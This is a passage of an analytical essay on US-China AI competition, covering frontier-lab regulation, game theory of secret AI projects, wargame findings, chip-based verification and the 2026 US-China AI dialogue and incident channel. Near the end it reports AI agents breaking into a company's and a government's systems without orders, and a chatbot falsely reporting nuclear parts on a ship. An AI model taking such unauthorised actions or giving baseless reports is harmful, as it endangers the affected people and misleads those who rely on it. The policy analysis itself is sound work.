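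A law that applied to every frontier developer would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the government rather than each other. It would also bind firms that refused to cooperate, which is why Amodei prefers regulation. Critics think it would still protect the established companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new firms could not afford to comply, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the call to slow down came from the company then winning the commercial race. These are good reasons for someone other than the leading firms to write the rules, but they don't show that the danger is exaggerated, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed.

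### How rivalry between states reaches the firms

American law would not slow Chinese developers. Amodei says he rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. He wants to combine slower development with export controls that keep advanced chips from China. Competition between states affects how much restraint an American company thinks it can recommend.

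When one American company delays, the national lead need not shrink, because its American competitors can continue. A rule that delays all of them could shrink it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Suppose each wait set the United States back a full 75 days and Chinese firms kept up their present speed. Three waits would then set it back about seven and a half months, which could erase most or all of the American lead. The actual loss would be smaller, since human researchers could keep working and Chinese firms would have fewer new American models to learn from.

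State rivalry can also make a company slow down. In its February policy, Anthropic says that models able to automate AI research would probably need protection even against theft backed by the most capable governments. During its autumn delay, the company moved the training of sensitive models to isolated groups of computers and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. If a foreign intelligence service could steal the next model as soon as Anthropic finished it, finishing it six weeks sooner would also give that service the model six weeks sooner.

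## What rivals can observe of each other, and what they can promise

A spy who steals a rival's model can learn how good it is, but governments usually have to guess. A wrong guess can lead them to attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one. Even if they knew how good a rival's AI was, they would not know what the rival intends to do with it, so they also have to decide which of the rival's promises to believe.

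### Secret projects and mistaken attacks

Two governments may each have private reasons to expect victory, like the rivals in the earlier example who both put their chances at 65 percent. They can't resolve this disagreement by talking, because each gains from overstating its strength. A government that claims to have a powerful secret AI system may be telling the truth, but it would have reason to make the same claim if it had no such system.

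The table below uses illustrative payoffs to apply Debs and Monteiro's theory of hidden arming to a state that could build a dominant AI system. In each cell, the first number is that state's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0, 0 | -2, -3 |
| State builds | 4, -10 | -8, -3 |

If the rival could see the project, it would attack, because losing 3 is better than losing 10. The state knows this and doesn't build, so there is no war. If the rival can't see anything, peace can't be guaranteed, because a state that expected its rival to wait would build, and a rival that expected it to build would attack. In the only stable outcome, the state builds 30 percent of the time and the rival attacks 40 percent of the time. Because the rival can't tell whether the state has built, 70 percent of its attacks hit a state that has built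 nothing.

The rival's spies can deter a secret project without being perfect. If they never raised false alarms and would catch such a project more than a third of the time, the state would lose on average by building one, so it would hold back.

Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. If the rival in the example lost only 1 by attacking, a 10 percent suspicion would be enough to justify an attack, and nine in ten attacks made on that suspicion would hit a country that wasn't arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons the United States had gone to war over.

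A government that openly attacked a nuclear power could lose far more than 10, so the theory applies better to covert sabotage, where the losses are small enough for a government to try it on weak evidence.

Openness prevents war in the example because it makes the threat of attack precise, but it can also frighten the side that turns out to be weaker. In October 1961 the American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that even after a surprise attack, the United States could retaliate with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. This reassured Americans who had feared a Soviet lead in missiles, but it also exposed Soviet weakness, which many historians count among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

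An AI leader that reveals the size of its lead could calm or alarm a follower, depending on what the follower already believes. Proof that the gap is four months should calm a follower that fears it is two years behind, but could alarm one that believes it is level. The leader can't avoid this problem by disclosing only reassuring facts, because its rival will learn to treat silence as bad news.

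### Is it safer to hurry through the uncertainty?

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about how speed affects this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when rivals don't know what each other's systems can do or how the other side would react to a threat. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period gives rivals more chances to make a serious misjudgement, so she would shorten it by developing AGI quickly and fairly openly. States and companies could keep their designs secret but would let others see test results, the scale of training runs and signs such as energy use.

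Kreps also expects AGI to make crises safer by simulating how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade. Governments with compatible simulations might then agree on the likely consequences of a move even if they disagreed on other matters. This part of her argument is less convincing, because a government would have reason to distrust any simulation its rival had helped design. Kreps also concedes that shared systems could reinforce errors if leaders treated their output as neutral truth.

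Brundage thinks unbridled competition is itself the danger, because companies and countries will cut corners to be first. He points out that outside testers now typically get a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better testing methods and partly to competition.

Kreps and Brundage also forecast very different timelines. In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people.

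Suppose the ambiguous period would last 20 years, with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year. The total risk would be about 18 percent. If racing shortened the period to four years but raised the yearly risk to 5 percent, the total would be almost the same. Racing therefore reduces the total risk only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. If Brundage's dates are roughly right, little of the ambiguous period remains, so racing could not shorten it much.

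Kreps's proposal depends on both openness and speed, but a close race discourages openness. She recognises this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. The Cold War supports her case for openness better than her case for speed. From the early 1960s, reconnaissance satellites let each superpower count the other's missile sites, which reduced uncertainty without either side having to build faster.

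### What people do in exercises

No AGI crisis has happened yet, so researchers have used role-playing games to study how one might unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played for a total of almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI.

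The teams often reached that goal at the same time, so the games frequently ended with several powerful AI systems instead of one. Spying was widespread, and theft of models or secret algorithms was among the most common events in all the games. American companies usually sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Companies assured governments that they took safety seriously but often gave it low priority internally.

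Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, players struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators came to see an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical, and became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if one was in place.

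These findings come from what the three senior facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an independent specialist. Words such as "often" and "generally" can't be turned into a probability of war. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players probably arrived expecting a crisis. Games also averaged under five hours, which left players little time to build the trust that real diplomats might develop over years.

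Players in other exercises have shown more restraint. Reid Pauly examined records of Cold War wargames in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the American officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Players of Intelligence Rising may have been more willing to use force because the rules presented the rival's success as an irreversible defeat, or because most military action falls well short of nuclear war.

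Games are most useful for revealing moves and misunderstandings that a planner working alone would miss. Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An opposing team will think of some of them. But players don't suffer the real consequences of misjudging an opponent, so role-play can show how a war might start but provides very little evidence of how often one would.

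### Making promises last

The earlier example of a bargain with an expiry date shows how strong a guarantee to the follower would have to be. When war cost each side 2, war was worth 3 to the follower and the best believable deal was worth only 1. Suppose something beyond the leader's control assured the follower of a share *f* of the benefits in every later period. Peace would then be worth 1 + 9*f* to the follower, so a share of just over 22 percent would be enough to prevent an attack. The leader would keep the rest of the later benefits, worth 7, compared with 3 from war.

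Both sides would gain from such an arrangement, but it needs something that the leader can't take back. A treaty promising the follower a share of the profits wouldn't qualify. Copies of the leader's model running on chips in the follower's territory might qualify, but the leader would give away much of its lead. A secure nuclear arsenal is harder to take away, but it protects only the follower's survival, not its share of new medicines or economic growth.

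The main proposals for stability deal with different fears:

| Proposal | Fear it addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | An attack will wreck our AI | Our own preparations |
| Assurance | The leader will dominate us | Belief in the leader's promises |
| Mutual restraint | Our rival will rush ahead if we don't | Similar restraint by the rival |
| Verified limits | Our rival is cheating | Access for inspectors |
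| Sharing the gains | Coming second will be ruinous | A share the leader can't take back |

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends combining mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, which has an advantage over relying on any one of them. Restraint slows the shift in power, leaving more time for bargaining. Assurance makes the shift less frightening, and resilience limits the damage if the other two fail.

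Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies mainly on resilience. Its great advantage is that the United States could start without China's agreement or trust. But resilience doesn't relieve a follower's fear of domination, and the follower may attack before the protections are finished.

Some protective measures also conflict with openness. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists concealing AGI facilities, along with hardening them, as a way to make an attack look futile. But concealment would leave the rival knowing as little as it does in the example based on Debs and Monteiro, where most attacks hit a state that had built nothing. Spare capacity that the rival can see protects a project without adding to the risk of such mistaken attacks.

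#### Checking a limit on AI

Rivals could more easily promise each other restraint if each could check that the other was keeping to it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are mixed and often look identical, so inspectors would need to see a country's military and commercial secrets.

Rivals could reveal less by letting inspectors check their chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would record every large training run, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched those records. Governments would also track new chips from the few factories that can make them.

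Random sampling can detect even small diversions of declared chips. If a developer diverted 1 percent of its declared chips to a secret run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip, even if the developer had a million chips. They would find nothing if the secret run used chips in an undeclared building. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a cheat needed to hide.

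Even limited inspections can help an attacker. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject agreements because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose their weaknesses. In the 1990s, Iraq accused United Nations inspectors of spying, and American officials later acknowledged that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence. An AI developer would worry about revealing its training methods, its security flaws and the location of its chips.

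Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set standards that make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might use separate hardware for military systems, or marks that others can verify. Companies would have a reason to comply if governments paid more for approved systems or shut other systems out of valuable markets. But a rival might most fear a civilian laboratory that is automating its own research, and the standards would correctly label that project as civilian. The standards could therefore reduce confusion about weapons without limiting an attempt to build superintelligence.

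### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed on talks, warnings and the principle of human control, but not on any limit to AI capability. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful because it ruled out letting software start a nuclear war, but it required little of either government, since neither wanted to do that. It also set up no way to check compliance.

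US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The next important talks took place in New York on 20 September 2026. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), Vice Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for eight hours, and Greer said that export controls on chips were not on the agenda. The two sides could therefore discuss shared dangers without first settling their dispute over export controls, the most bitter part of the competition.

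After President Trump received Xi in Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

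The US and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents without most of the details it would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the channel had no starting date, no definition of an incident and no list of the information each side would share. According to Huxiu, the governments had not settled who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security, and China didn't want one side to decide alone.

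*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent said in early November he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. This could help even if the two countries don't trust each other, because better tests for dangerous behaviour make Chinese models safer for Americans too. However, a test that measures how well a model can hack may also help its developer make it better at hacking.

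Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent claimed they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese account reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

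TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments would also have to decide what "major" and "involved" mean. An officer who approves 50 targets a minute on a computer's advice is involved in some sense. The promise would be nearly impossible to verify, because an outsider watching an attack can't tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

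UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and Chinese governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether officials met that day and, if so, what they agreed. The November summit is therefore better evidence of continuing political interest than of progress on the details. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

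Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argues that cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Near-parity gives China a reason to reject any limit that would keep it behind, and gives the United States a reason to reject one that would let China catch up. An agreement on accidents is therefore more likely than one on capability.

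### When an accident looks like an attack

According to a CNN report relayed by Huxiu, an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

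If the account is accurate, people accepted the chatbot's mistake and prepared to act on it, and the incident was prevented only because someone checked. A promise to keep humans involved would not have been enough without a rule that someone examine the evidence independently. An incident channel would have helped only if the Americans had used it to ask about the ship, and they might not have done so for fear of warning a smuggler.

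The channel is better suited to accidents by AI agents, which can break into foreign computers without any government ordering it. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company in July, and VOA reports that Australia later said another OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a Chinese company's agent got into the control system of an American power station during a crisis, American officials could trace the intrusion to China but could not easily tell whether the Chinese government had intended it.

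Suppose they think an attack and an accident are equally likely, and that China would promptly report 80 percent of accidents and falsely report 20 percent of attacks as accidents. A report from Beijing then lowers their estimate of the chance that the intrusion is an attack from 50 to 20 percent. But silence raises it to 80 percent, so the channel could make a crisis worse if China's government stayed silent only because the company had not told it about the accident.

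Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

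A high threshold would avoid many trivial messages, but it could leave out the most useful warnings. An agent that has entered a power station's network but done no damage would fall below a threshold based on harm, yet its discovery could cause great alarm. The governments could therefore set a lower threshold for military and nuclear networks than for ordinary businesses.

A government that reports an intrusion as an accident would be far more believable if it also handed over a list of the computers the agent had entered and the means of shutting it down. An attacker could easily claim an accident, but it would be much less willing to provide this information, since doing so would wreck its own operation. The disclosure would also reveal something about how the agents built by the government's companies work, and Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well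 the two sides protect such information.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable arrangement in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Such arrangements also require the other side to answer, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. More recent contacts are encouraging. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two armed forces held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and met again in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea and in the air.

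A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. A treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy lead the new AI dialogue, so a warning sent through their offices would have to reach the officers watching military networks before those officers recommended a response.
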